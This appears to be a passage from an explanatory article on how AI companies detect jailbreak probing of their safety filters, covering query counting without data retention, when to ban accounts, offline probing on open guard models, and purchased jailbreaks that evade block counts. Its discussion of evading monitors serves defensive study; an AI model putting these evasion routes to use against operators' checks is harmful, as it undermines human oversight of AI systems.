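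OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. For these customers, it adds checks that can block individual suspicious requests, and it still limits access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. This suggests that it can count flagged requests without keeping their text. Counting would be enough to notice a crude search, but it would not let anyone reconstruct an operation like the one in 2025 from old conversations.

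If a company delays action, an automated search may finish before a seven-day warning period ends, and closing the account afterwards does not take back an answer or a working jailbreak. But acting at once shows the attacker which query led to detection. The company might therefore respond immediately to the most dangerous requests and delay bans for the rest. Late reviews are also useful because the company can use the stored queries to see how the attack developed and to retrain its filter.

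### Probing that happens somewhere else

Monitoring cannot cover an open model running on the attacker's own computer, because no operator is counting the queries. Chen and colleagues state that their detector cannot catch an attack prepared entirely offline.

The researchers combined their detection method with a classifier trained to resist images altered to fool a different network. An ordinary classifier misclassified 73.8% of such images, compared with 14.4% for the specially trained one. The training also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The altered images had not been adapted to this training, so a determined attacker might do better.

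An attack prepared on an open guard model is more likely to work on a company's secret filter if the two are similar. If the first attempts fail, the attacker has to probe the real service, where the company can detect the probing. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak doesn't trigger any blocks, so counting blocked requests won't reveal them. The company would have to recognise the jailbreak itself or link the buyer's requests to those of other buyers.
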